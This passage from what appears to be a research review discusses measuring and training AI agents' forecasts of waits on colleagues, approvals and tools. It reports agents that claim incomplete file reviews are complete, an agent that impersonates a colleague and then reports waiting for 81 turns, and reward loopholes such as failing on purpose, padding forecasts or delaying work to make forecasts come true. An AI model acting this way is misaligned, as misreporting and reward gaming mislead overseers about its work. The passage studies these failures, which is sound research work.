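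Even when delegation helps, the main agent still needs to check that the work is complete. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 file reviews in which six models were either required to use subagents or barred from using them. The models covered more of the files with subagents. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent usually claimed in its final report that it was complete or failed to mention the gap. It could easily catch this by comparing the report with the log of opened files, whereas rereading all the files would take much of the effort it had saved by delegating.

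## How to test whether the dependent parts are the problem

An agent that underestimates how long a two-hour approval will take may be neglecting the approval because someone else controls it, or the agent may misjudge anything that takes two hours. To tell these apart, a tester has to compare the agent's forecasts for a two-hour wait and for two hours of its own work, giving it equally good evidence about both. No published experiment appears to have done this while keeping the rest of the task the same.

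| Study | What differed between runs | What the agents forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | The task | How long the whole run would take |
| Lin and colleagues | The task and the kind of budget | Remaining tokens, or dollars, weeks and storage |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether tool results arrived late | Nothing |
| Khatua and colleagues | Whether one agent or two did the work | Nothing |
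| Szlatincsán and colleagues | What the agents could see and share | A partner's next action, but not their own |

The following design is therefore a proposal, and the figures in its examples are invented.

### Matched tasks

Suppose an agent has to write a report on customer complaints. The report takes about 20 minutes of work, but the agent can't finish it without a file that sorts several thousand complaints by topic. The tester prepares four versions of the task, in which the file comes from a slow program, a colleague, another agent, or the agent itself, which has to read and sort the complaints without subagents. The file is equally good and takes equally long in every version, and the other 20 minutes of work stay the same. If the agent's forecasts differ between versions, the difference must come from who or what supplies the file.

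The agent must be able to do the whole task alone, as with the puzzles that Sun and colleagues used.

The version in which the agent sorts the complaints itself is the hardest to match in duration. A tester can make the colleague reply after exactly 120 minutes, but needs trial runs to find how many complaints take the agent about that long to sort. The agent's speed also changes with the load on the provider's machines. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) measured several model providers' response times over five days and found that they fluctuated differently from day to day. Running all four versions on the same days keeps a slow day from affecting only one of them.

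This version is still worth the effort, because forecast errors can depend on task length alone. In Garikaparthi's tests, the small model OLMo3-7B forecast 1.15 times the actual duration on trivial tasks but only 0.39 times on very hard ones, which generally took longer. Such a model would overestimate a short job of its own and underestimate a colleague's long one, even if it made no distinction between its own work and a colleague's.

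### A controlled delay or failure rate

The tester randomly assigns each run an average delay of 30, 60, 120 or 240 minutes. *LEAP* (2026) also added delays, though only 2 or 5 seconds per tool step, to both of the setups it compared. It measured how much time a faster way of running agents saves, not what the agents expected.

An experiment can include long delays without taking long to run. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) simulates a project in which an agent manages two workers in Cairo. The simulated clock runs at normal speed while the agent works and jumps ahead when it waits. File dates and any clock the agent can read have to jump too, or the agent may notice that little real time has passed.

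The delays should vary from run to run, with a few very long ones, as real delays do. In the runs *AOSpec* (2026) analyzed, the 17% of tool calls that lasted a second or more took up 97% of all tool time. *TraceLab* (2026) also found that a few slow calls dominate tool time, and that the type of tool is not enough to predict a delay. If every reply took exactly 120 minutes, the test would not show whether an agent allows for the occasional reply that takes a day.

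An agent cannot forecast a randomly assigned delay without evidence, so some sessions have to include a record of, say, 20 earlier requests, with waits drawn from the same distribution as the coming one. When the agent sorts the complaints itself, it needs a record of the same number of earlier sorting times. Without such records, forecasting the same wait every time is reasonable and is not evidence of neglect.

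A tester can vary the chance of failure in the same way, for example by making the colleague's file unusable in 10%, 30% or 50% of runs. For the agent's own version, the tester chooses complaints hard enough that the agent fails about as often in trial runs.

### Separate forecasts for each part

The wording of the question matters. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked "How long will it take you to complete this task", which suited tasks that agents do alone. When a colleague is involved, an agent could reasonably count only its own working time. It is safer to ask how long it will be until a specific event, such as how many minutes will pass before the finished report is in the shared folder.

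Asking about each part can also hide the error that the tester is looking for. An agent can't leave a colleague out of its forecast if the question is how long the colleague will take. The tester can get around this by asking in three ways, each in its own fresh sessions:

- Ask only for the total.
- Ask for a list of stages with the minutes for each, without naming any stage. The tester then sorts the stages into own work and waiting, and counts a missing wait as zero minutes.
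- Ask directly how long the file will take to arrive.

If the agent answers "two hours" to the direct question but its list of stages has no wait in it, it had a reasonable estimate and did not use it.

The agent then does the task in another session without the forecast. The log records when the agent sent its request, when the file arrived, and what the agent did in between. Any work the agent did while waiting must count as its own work, but that time must be added to the total only once.

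### Repeated runs

Each version needs several runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks and varied the agents' information, reasoning, instructions to check their work, time limit and model. They ran every combination five times, and in 42% of the combinations the agent finished in some runs but not in others. They concluded that a reliable comparison needs about five runs per combination.

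They tested every combination because one setting can change the effect of another. For example, more time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Similarly, an agent might forecast a colleague's short delays well but long ones badly. The tester therefore needs to pair each of the four sources with each of the four delays, which makes 16 versions of each task. Ten tasks with five runs of each version would require 800 runs.

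Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's 666 runs without a time limit cost about $10,000 at list prices, or $15 each. At that price, 800 runs would cost $12,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because in a quarter of the runs the agent itself would do up to four hours of sorting. Forecasts are much cheaper than runs, so a tester can collect many more of them.

The margin of error should still reflect that there are only ten tasks. Forecasts for the same task tend to be wrong in the same way, so a hundred forecasts for ten tasks contain less information than one forecast for each of a hundred tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole tasks instead of single forecasts to calculate margins of error for live agents.

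### Conditions that separate the causes

If the agent does worse on the colleague's delay than on its own work, the tester still has to find out why. The four candidate causes respond differently to help, so the tester adds help in three steps, each on top of the one before:

1. The prompt asks the agent to list everything the task depends on before it forecasts.
2. The prompt also includes the record of earlier waits.
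3. The prompt also gives the exact duration of every stage in the coming run, so the agent only has to combine them.

Suppose the wait averages 120 minutes and takes exactly that long in this run. The table shows how many minutes the agent might allow for it.

| Fault | Task alone | With a list | With past waits | With every duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the wait out | 0 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
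| Does not know how long it takes | 30 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Discounts the evidence | 30 | 30 | 45 | 120 |

The agent that leaves out the wait includes it once it lists the stages, although it still has to guess how long the wait will be. The agent that lacks information gets no help from the list, but corrects its forecast when given the record. Its error does not count as dependency neglect. The agent that discounts the evidence knows about the wait and has the record, but still allows only 45 minutes. This is the clearest case of dependency neglect if the agent properly uses the record of its own past work. Leaving out the wait is also neglect if the task description mentioned the colleague and the agent is less likely to leave out its own stages.

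An agent can get all of these figures right and still combine them wrongly. The error then appears only in the total, and giving the agent every duration doesn't remove it. Adding 20 and 120 is too easy a test, so some tasks should let work and waiting overlap. If the agent can do 10 of its 20 minutes of work during the wait, the total is 130 minutes instead of 140. *TCP* (2025) found that models planned joint projects better when the steps had to follow one another than when two people could work at the same time. Those models are old, but the difference is a reason to include both kinds of task. For comparison, the tester should also include tasks with overlapping stages that are all the agent's own work.

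Adding text to a prompt can change a forecast, whatever the text says. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which diagnoses why security agents fail, controls for this by running the same task with no added message, with a message that removes the suspected obstacle, and with a placebo message. In a forecasting test, a good placebo would ask the agent to list the steps of its own work or give it a record of how long those steps took. Asking for the list would also show whether the agent overlooks steps in general. The security study judges each message mainly by the checkpoint it should affect, and secondarily by whether the whole task succeeds. In a forecasting test, that checkpoint is the forecast of the wait.

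The tester should also check that the agent wrote the list. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling agents to verify an answer had little effect on how they verified it, while a dedicated verification tool changed their behavior substantially.

### Scoring each part by ratio and slope

Suppose the agent makes the following forecasts when a colleague supplies the file.

| Part | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
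|---|---|---|---|
| Own work | 60 min | 20 min | 3 |
| Colleague's file | 30 min | 120 min | 0.25 |
| Whole task | 90 min | 140 min | 0.64 |

The total looks only mildly low, but the ratios for the two parts differ by a factor of 12. That factor alone does not prove neglect, because the two parts also differ in length. The version in which the agent sorts the complaints itself shows how much length matters. If the agent forecasts 90 minutes for 120 minutes of its own sorting, that ratio is 0.75. The factor of 12 then splits into two:

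3 / 0.25 = (3 / 0.75) × (0.75 / 0.25) = 4 × 3.

The factor of 4 compares a short job with a long one, both of which the agent does itself. Only the factor of 3 compares the agent's work with a colleague's on jobs of the same length. A factor of 4 from length alone is plausible, because Opus 4.8's forecasts in the August study had a slope of 0.24. An agent with that slope that forecasts 60 minutes for a 20-minute job would forecast about 92 minutes for a 120-minute one.

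To combine many runs, the tester takes the geometric mean of each ratio, but this fails if any forecast is zero. Two of Fable 5.1's forecasts in *AgentTime* were zero minutes. Zeros matter even more here, because a wait that the agent leaves out counts as zero. The tester should therefore report how often the agent left the wait out and calculate the ratio from the remaining forecasts.

The slope shows whether the forecast follows the delay. If the average delay rises from 30 to 240 minutes and the forecast rises only from 30 to 45, the slope is

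log(45/30) / log(240/30) ≈ 0.2.

The delay became eight times as long, but the agent's forecast became only one and a half times as long. The forecast is exactly right for the 30-minute delay, so a test with only short delays would miss the problem.

A slope below 1 can be reasonable when the record contains only a few very different waits, because a careful forecaster should then move its estimate toward what is usual for such requests. The tester can allow for this by comparing the slope with the agent's slope for its own sorting, where the record is equally long and the past durations should vary about as much. The tester can also compare the agent with a simple rule that predicts the average of the past waits.

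For failure rates, the tester can compare the probability the agent states with the one the tester assigned. If a colleague is set to deliver a usable file in 70% of runs, and an agent with a good record of that colleague's past deliveries puts the chance at 95%, the agent is 25 points too optimistic, however the next few runs turn out. Outcomes alone would be much less informative, because this colleague has a 15% chance of delivering at least nine times in ten runs, which would make the 95% look right.

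Hathidara points out that a confidence score can rank successes above failures just because some tasks are easier than others, or because later steps of an attempt contain more clues. A good ranking would therefore not be enough. Comparing versions of the same task, with all forecasts made before each attempt starts, removes both explanations.

### Pinball loss for cautious forecasts

Someone who has promised the report by five o'clock needs more than an average. The tester can ask for a time by which the agent is 90% sure the file will have arrived, and score the answer with pinball loss. For a forecast *f*, an actual time *y* and a level *q*, the loss is

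*q* × (*y* − *f*) if the file arrives later than forecast, and

(1 − *q*) × (*f* − *y*) if it arrives earlier.

At the 90% level, *q* is 0.9, so a forecast loses 0.9 points for each minute it is too low and 0.1 for each minute it is too high. If the file takes 120 minutes, a forecast of 30 minutes is 90 minutes too low and loses 81 points, while a forecast of 210 minutes is 90 too high and loses 9.

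This asymmetry makes the honest answer the best one. Raising the forecast by a minute adds 0.1 to the loss if the file would have arrived by then anyway, and subtracts 0.9 if it would not. The expected loss is lowest where these effects balance, which is the time by which the file has a 90% chance of arriving. At the 50% level, the loss weights both kinds of error equally, so the best answer is the median. The range score that Lin and colleagues used lacks this property, since it can reward ranges that often miss.

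Pinball loss is measured in minutes, so long waits produce larger losses than short jobs even when the forecasts are equally good. To compare the parts, the tester can divide the agent's average loss for each part by that of a simple rule, such as always giving the 90th percentile of the past durations in the record. A result above 1 means the agent did worse than the rule. The tester should also check whether the file arrived by the forecast time in about 90% of cases, as it would if the agent were well calibrated.

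### Unfinished runs

Leaving out unfinished runs makes waits look shorter than they are. Suppose a tester sends five requests to real colleagues and stops after 240 minutes. Three replies arrive after 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the other two have not arrived by then. The average wait for the three replies is 70 minutes. Counting each missing reply as 240 minutes raises the average to 138, which is still too low because those waits were longer than 240 minutes. The median of all five waits is 120 minutes however long the missing replies take, since both take longer than the other three.

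Kaplan–Meier curves account for unfinished runs, even when those runs stop at different times. At each moment, they estimate the share of requests still unanswered from all the runs the tester was still observing. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses these curves to report its agents' outcomes. The method assumes that when observation ends is unrelated to how long the reply would have taken. If an agent gives up because waiting seems hopeless, the tester should record that as a separate outcome.

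In the controlled design, the tester knows the assigned delay even if a run stops early, so early stopping mainly affects the measurement of the agent's own work. Discarding unfinished runs can still distort the results badly. On one of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, 38% of the runs did not finish and so received no score.

A wait can also be the agent's own fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. Recording all of this as a colleague's delay would attribute the problem to the wrong part of the task. The tester should start counting the wait when a valid request reaches the right recipient, and attribute any time lost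 before that to the agent.

### Simulated colleagues who answer too promptly

Language models can play the colleagues, but they tend to be too reliable. Ahmed and Khalil built their simulation from a real project in which GPT-6.1 Sol directed two workers assembling desk lamps in Cairo. Real technicians missed the promised time in 3 of 5 cases, but in the main simulated runs, the technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises.

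The cause was an error in the facts given to the simulator. Only one technician had a record of lateness, and the others followed their descriptions, so a check against those descriptions found nothing wrong. Ahmed and Khalil found the error only when they compared the simulated rates with the real ones.

An agent that expected real technicians to be late would have looked too pessimistic in this simulation. Simulations can also make delays too common. All 44 long car rides in the simulation took longer than promised, compared with 4 of 6 in reality.

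The workers' mistakes had a similar problem. When the language model decided what went wrong, all nine mistakes were late reports or detours of a few minutes. Ahmed and Khalil then had a program draw the mistakes at random, at close to the real rates, and used the model only to act them out. A forecasting test should likewise use a program to set each delay and a model to write the reply.

Real rates are also uncertain. With 3 broken promises out of 5, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 85%. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that measuring it to within 10 percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 projects like theirs. A test of neglect only requires that the agent's record and its actual waits come from the same distribution. The tester needs the exact real-world rate only to say how large the error would be in practice.

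### Delays that move together

Delays often have a shared cause. According to *ThunderAgent* (2026), the response times of remote tools vary with network conditions, queues, service load and request limits. If two approvals each have a 10% chance of being a day late, the chance that at least one is late is 19% when the delays are independent, but 10% when both are caused by the same person's absence. An agent that answers "10%" may therefore have understood the situation better than a tester who assumes independence.

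Runs in the experiment can also share a cause of delay. Fifty runs on one busy afternoon may all wait in the same queue, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single run. Spreading the runs over many days and letting a program set the delays both help.

### Prompts and forecasts that change the result

An agent may learn what the test is about if its tasks always include a late colleague or its prompt mentions coordination. The tester can mix in tasks that need nobody else and tasks in which the colleague answers at once. An agent that adds two hours to everything would then do badly. The wording should also stay the same across versions except for the supplier's name. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests showed that small differences in phrasing matter less than whose time the question seems to be about.

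A forecast can also change what the agent does next. An agent that expects a two-hour wait may send its request earlier, ask someone else, or sort the complaints itself. Any of these could be sensible, but would make the original forecast look wrong. Making forecasts in separate sessions prevents this at the start of a task, and replaying recorded runs prevents it later in the task. The running agent may still finish without waiting for the colleague, so the tester should record every run in which it does. In those runs, the assigned delay is still a fair standard for the forecast of when the file will arrive, but not for the forecast of the total time, which no longer includes the wait.

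## How to train agents to forecast the dependent parts

Researchers have trained agents to forecast their own success, the correctness of an answer they pass on, and the tokens they still need. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to forecast how long a colleague will take or whether a partner will deliver. The same methods could apply to waits and approvals. The existing experiments show how such training can go wrong.

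### Rewarding an honest forecast

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks and gets a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely. To teach forecasting, the trainer bases part of the reward on how well the agent's forecast matched what happened. The scoring formula matters because the agent learns to give the forecast that gets the highest reward, which may not be its best estimate.

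Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of accepting a change. An agent that reports 90% has an expected loss of

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33,

while an agent that reports 60% has an expected loss of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If the true chance is *p* and the agent reports *c*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². No forecast can reduce the first term, and the second is zero only when *c* = *p*.

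A similar formula, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, can teach an agent to exaggerate. If the true chance of success is 60%, forecasting 100% gives an average loss of 0.40, lower than the 0.48 from forecasting 60%. Hathidara tried this formula and five others on recorded runs of an online shopping task. All six made the agent's confidence much better at ranking successes above failures, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a forecast reward. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so the similar results don't show that the formulas are equally good at teaching an agent to report honest probabilities.

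For waiting times, the trainer can use the pinball loss from the previous section, which rewards an honest answer to "by when are you 90% sure the file will have arrived?"

### Combining forecasts with the task

The agent also has to keep trying to do the task. A common combined reward is

success − *λ*(*c* − success)²,

where success is 1 or 0 and *λ* sets the weight of the forecast. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, point out a loophole when *λ* is 1. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero then earns as much as a right answer with a stated confidence of zero.

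The loophole gets worse as *λ* rises. An honest agent with a chance *p* of success scores *p* − *λp*(1 − *p*) on average, while an agent that fails on purpose and predicts failure scores 0. If *λ* is 1, the honest agent averages *p*², which is only 0.01 when its chance of success is 10%. If *λ* is 2, failing on purpose scores higher whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

Xuan and colleagues close the loophole by giving a right answer a reward of 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *c*)²) and a wrong one −*β*₂*c*², so every right answer gets at least 1 and no wrong answer gets more than 0. But *β*₁ and *β*₂ need to be equal. If *β*₁ is twice *β*₂, an agent with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by reporting 75% confidence. In tests on small search agents, their training cut calibration error by up to 68% and kept accuracy competitive.

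### Learning from groups of attempts

Hathidara trained an agent to forecast, at every step of a task, whether the attempt would succeed. The agent used the small model Qwen2.5-7B and did household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation.

1. The agent makes six attempts at each task.
2. At every step, it writes its next action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that this attempt will succeed.
3. When the attempt ends, its result becomes the correct answer for every step in it.
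4. Each step earns 1 − (*c* − result)², with small additional rewards for a readable format and for how the confidence values are spread.
5. The training compares each attempt's result, and each step's score, with the average for the six attempts. It reinforces whatever did better than average.

After 120 rounds of four tasks each, expected calibration error had fallen from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The better forecasts did not lower the agent's success rate, which stayed at about 20%.

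Much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts are longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that forecast 5% at every step would have almost no calibration error and about as good a Brier score as the trained agents.

The first three steps of each attempt are better evidence because the success rate there was about 20%. Always forecasting 20% would give a Brier score of 0.16, while the trained agents scored 0.14 to 0.16 and the untrained agent scored 0.23. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success was 49% for the untrained agent and 56% to 66% for the trained agents. Training therefore taught the agents slightly more than the average success rate.

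### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Hathidara then checked whether the agent had learned to recognize hard tasks or attempts that were going badly. Comparing the agent's confidence across tasks tests the first, and comparing its confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task tests the second.

Training most clearly helped the agent recognize hard tasks sooner. Before training, its most likely answer at the first step was 50% on all 64 tasks in one check. After training, its first forecasts ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, up from 0.56. Among attempts at the same task, however, the first forecasts were still no better than chance, and forecasts from the first three steps did not measurably improve. That comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, so it could have missed a modest gain.

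Part of the reason is how the training compares attempts. If all six attempts at a task fail, there is no successful attempt to compare them with. Lower confidence still scores better at every step, including the first, so the agent learns that the task is hard.

Under the scoring rule, an agent also gains more from recognizing hard tasks than from telling apart attempts at the same task. Suppose half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. An agent that says 50% every time has a Brier score of 0.25. It can lower the score to 0.09 by using the task descriptions to tell the easy tasks from the hard ones. Telling attempts apart can then lower the score by at most 0.09, and it requires noticing clues that appear during the run.

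In a second simulation, TextWorld, the agent got better at ranking attempts at the same task during the first three steps. But Hathidara also trained a control agent with rewards only for the task and the format, and it did about as well, so the forecast reward may not have caused the improvement.

When a task depends on others, an agent needs to know before it starts that one project's reviewers are slower than another's, which resembles recognizing a hard task. It also needs to notice partway through that a reviewer has stopped responding, which is more like recognizing a bad attempt. These results give little reason to expect that a reward based on final outcomes will teach the second skill.

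### Passing on confidence with the work

An agent that receives another agent's work has to judge whether the work is right. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) have the agent that did the work forecast whether it is right and pass that forecast on.

In the sequential setup, a planner splits a question into parts. One agent searches for the answer to the first part and reports its answer, the evidence and the probability that the answer is right. A second agent uses this report to answer the whole question, and can search further if the probability is low. In the fusion setup, two agents answer the first part separately and both report to the final agent. In the review setup, the second agent checks a complete answer to a logic or math problem.

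The first agent gets one reward for a correct answer and another, based on the Brier score, for a written analysis of the answer's reliability. A further training signal adjusts the probability directly. The software reads this probability from the model's internal scores for two marker tokens, which worked better than having the model write a number.

The second agent then trains on the first one's actual reports, including the wrong ones. Fan and colleagues also hide the probability and check which words in the second agent's output become more or less likely. Those words depend on the probability, so training gives them more weight.

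The table shows average accuracy for agents based on Qwen3-8B. In the last two rows, the researchers hid or randomized the first agent's probability after training.

| | Sequential | Fusion | Logic review | Math review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained agent | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Trained team, no probability | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Trained team, with probability | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
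| Same team, probability hidden | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| Same team, random probability | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

In the sequential setup, the team did much better than a single agent when it had a probability and worse when it didn't. Hiding the probability removed 9 of the 11.5 points the team had gained, so the second agent relied on it. In the math reviews, hiding it removed only 1.3 of 5.8 points, so most of that gain must have come from other effects of the training.

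A badly calibrated probability can be worse than none. When Fan and colleagues left out the signal that directly adjusts the probability, accuracy in the fusion setup fell to 51.8%, below that of the team that passed along no probability.

The final agent also forecasts whether its own answer is right, and this forecast has to allow for mistakes in the report. Its Brier score improved from 0.45 to 0.19 in the sequential setup, and from 0.67 to 0.17 on harder questions with three handoffs. But the team answered only 20% of the harder questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 20% would have scored slightly better, at 0.16.

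This approach has the agent with the most information make the forecast, so the receiver needs to know less about its partner. It works only if the partner can supply a calibrated probability, and human reviewers usually don't. The receiver also learned from a single fixed partner built on the same model, so it may trust a different partner's probabilities too much or too little.

### Plans that cannot work

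A team can also fail because its plan was never feasible, even if every agent carries out its part correctly. For example, an agent may run a search without errors, but in a source that doesn't contain the answer. In *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to unjustified confidence in a plan and try to reduce them with a procedure instead of training.

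Their system has a planner, an executor and a diagnoser, each with a different record of earlier steps. The planner proposes nine next steps. Each agent rates them from 1 to 5 and predicts how the other two would rate them. If the planner's favorite step differs from the one the system selects, the diagnoser writes a warning into the planner's memory for later rounds.

Average accuracy on six sets of questions rose from 36.5% to 46.3%. The memory seems to matter most. Selecting plans without writing the warnings lowered accuracy on two of four sets, left it unchanged on one and raised it by less than a point on the fourth.

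Wang and colleagues' formula gives higher scores to plans that agents rate higher than they expect the others to, although they describe the selected plans as the ones whose ratings stay stable between agents. A plan that every agent rates 5 and expects the others to rate 5 gets the same score as a plan that every agent rates 1 and expects the others to rate 1. The study also measures how often the system succeeds, not whether its feasibility forecasts became more accurate, so it is evidence for recording past misjudgments but only indirect evidence about calibration.

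### Training forecasts of a remaining budget

Lin and colleagues found in tests that agents underestimate how many more tokens they will use, and also tried to train a model to predict this better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a small version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, first with 794 examples with correct answers and then with reinforcement learning.

The examples alone raised the accuracy of the model's feasibility judgments from 25.5% to about 90%. This gain overstates what the model learned about budgets. Half of the test cases were feasible, so always answering "impossible" would score 50%. The untrained model scored lower, probably in part because it did not follow the answer format.

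Ranges for token use were harder to predict. The untrained model's ranges contained the actual number of tokens 10.5% of the time, which rose to at most 47% after both stages of training. The results depended heavily on how wide the ranges in the training examples were. When those ranges extended 1,000 tokens to either side of the actual number, the model learned to give ranges that contained the actual number more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically wrong by 170%.

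Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely. The model answered "impossible" to everything or produced invalid answers. The reward probably explains why it answered "impossible" to everything. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, and a range that contained the true cost earned up to 1.8, depending on how narrow it was. Half the cases were feasible, so always answering "impossible" would earn 0.1 on average. The untrained model's ranges were right 10.5% of the time, so always giving a range would earn at most 0.5 × 0.105 × 1.8, or about 0.095.

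The same reward can later encourage optimism. Suppose the model's ranges improve enough to earn half the maximum reward on feasible tasks. If a task has a chance *p* of success, the model earns an average of 0.9*p* by giving a range and 0.2(1 − *p*) by answering "impossible". It does best by calling the task feasible whenever the chance of success is above 18%. Asking for a probability of success and scoring it with the Brier rule would avoid both problems.

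The models earned only 17% to 36% as much reward on a different task as on the one they trained on. In two of the three transfers, none of their ranges contained the true cost, so all of their reward there came from correct "impossible" answers. An agent trained on simulated approvals may therefore learn little about real ones. Training directly on real software fixes did not work well either, as the model gave valid answers only 53% of the time and no usable ranges.

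### What a training set would need

The matched tasks from the previous section, which change the supplier but keep the agent's own work the same, can be used for training as well as testing. If slow suppliers appeared only in tasks with harder work, the agent could learn to add time whenever a task looks hard, which would look like allowing for the supplier.

Delays in training have to vary between colleagues as well as between requests. If every colleague averages 120 minutes, the agent can learn to answer "120 minutes" and ignore the record of earlier waits. It has to use the record if one colleague averages five minutes and another two days. The training set, like the test set, also needs tasks that involve nobody else.

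Some colleagues should refuse, ask for changes or never reply, and how often they do so should vary from colleague to colleague. To learn to recognize a failing attempt, the agent needs attempts at the same task that end differently and contain a clue to the outcome, such as a request for a document the agent does not have. If a random draw decides each refusal and leaves no clue, the agent can learn only the refusal rate.

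The partners should include different models, ordinary programs and simulated people, and the trainer should keep some of them for the final test. What an agent learns about one kind of tool may not apply to another. In experiments by Xuan and colleagues, a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% with search on one set of factual questions. On a set of competition math problems, it fell from 97% to 87% when the model could run code. The questions differed as well as the tools, but an agent that trains only with a code runner might still trust a search engine too much.

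The agent also needs to see the facts that determine a delay, such as hardware and network conditions. Garikaparthi notes that these are missing from the prompt. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that training on timestamped tool calls may teach agents how long tools usually take, but they have not tested this.

Finally, the reward should score each part separately, because errors in the parts can cancel out in the total.

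### Learning the simulator and padding the forecast

*Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on waiting for simulated jobs on a computer cluster. Three kinds of job took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average, and the agent had to decide how long to sleep before checking whether a job was done. The models' weights did not change, but each prompt included the results of the previous round. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them over 12 rounds.

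Qwen3-Next slept for 60 seconds every time and still got competitive scores, because 60 seconds was enough for nearly all the jobs. It had not learned to tell the jobs apart, and the same wait would have failed on a job that took ten minutes. A trainer can detect this problem by testing the agent on delays well outside the range it trained on.

The scoring also often made sleeping too long the best strategy. She and her colleagues multiplied the number of checks by e^(lateness ÷ true duration), and lower scores were better. A second check doubled the score, while a single check had to be late by 69% of the job's duration to have the same effect.

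A proper scoring rule discourages padding, but only if people don't add other incentives. If users complain about late reports but not early ones, and the trainer turns their ratings into a reward, the agent will learn to promise Friday for work it expects to finish on Tuesday.

### Making the forecast come true

Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts gives it a reason to stretch its work to fit the forecast. In some of the runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko observed, the agent slept until a requested time had passed, even without such a reward. An agent could also delay the dependent part, for instance by putting off a reminder to a reviewer so that the reply does not come earlier than forecast.

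Some training rewards slowness directly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work within time limits. A correct answer earns a bonus proportional to

sin(π/2 × time used / time limit),

so an agent that uses half of the time gets 71% of the bonus and one that uses all of it gets 100%. The method helped the model meet deadlines. With a tight limit, it finished 53% of a set of competition math problems on time, compared with 30% before training. That may be a sensible goal when extra work improves the result. But if the limit were the agent's own forecast, this reward would teach it to forecast generously and then fill the time.

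Changing the scoring formula may not be enough to make an agent forecast honestly. Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasts that cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the one with the best expected score is generally not the honest one.

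Suppose an agent forecasts a chance *c* that a reviewer will finish by five o'clock. The reviewer sees the forecast and tries to meet it, so the true chance is 0.4 + 0.4*c*. If the agent says 67%, its forecast matches the true chance, and its expected Brier loss is 0.22. If the agent says 100%, the true chance rises to only 80%, but the expected loss falls to 0.20, so Brier scoring rewards the agent for claiming false certainty.

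Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a trainer can design rules that make the best answer to a yes-or-no question as close to honest as desired, if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is not possible in general when there are more than two outcomes. "Will the file arrive by five?" is therefore a safer training question than "When will the file arrive?"

Other methods change what the forecaster reports or what the trainer checks. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the scoring, which in a simple model removes the forecaster's incentive to manipulate the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers a separate forecast for each possible action, with the trainer scoring the forecast for the action taken. For example, an agent could forecast how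 long a reply will take if it sends a reminder and how long if it doesn't. However, an agent that chooses its own actions might still pick the one whose result is easiest to predict.

The simplest safeguard is to train the forecaster on recorded runs, as Lin and colleagues did, because its forecasts cannot change them. The incentive to make forecasts come true returns if the same agent later forecasts its own live tasks and its developer still rewards it for accuracy.

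## How to build an estimate that includes other people and agents

A developer can improve an agent's forecasts without training it, by having it follow a fixed procedure. The procedure keeps waits separate from the agent's own work and takes them from records:

1. List every person, tool and agent that has to act before the task is finished, and what each one has to deliver.
2. Estimate the agent's own work separately, and correct that estimate for past errors.
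3. Take each wait and each chance of refusal from records of similar requests.
4. Combine the parts, allowing for which ones run at the same time.
5. Revise the forecast after every event, including a long silence.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on agents, but there is evidence for several of its steps.

### Outside actors and own work

An agent can find many of the outside actors in the project's files. For example, a project's rules list who must approve a change, and its settings list the automated checks. The estimate should also include the work of checking the pieces and joining them together. *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (de Souza Santos, Magalhaes and Santos, 2026) surveyed ten software managers, one of whom described "explicitly considering the additional effort required for review, validation, and integration" when planning work that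 involves AI. The survey is small and does not show whether this made anyone's estimates more accurate.

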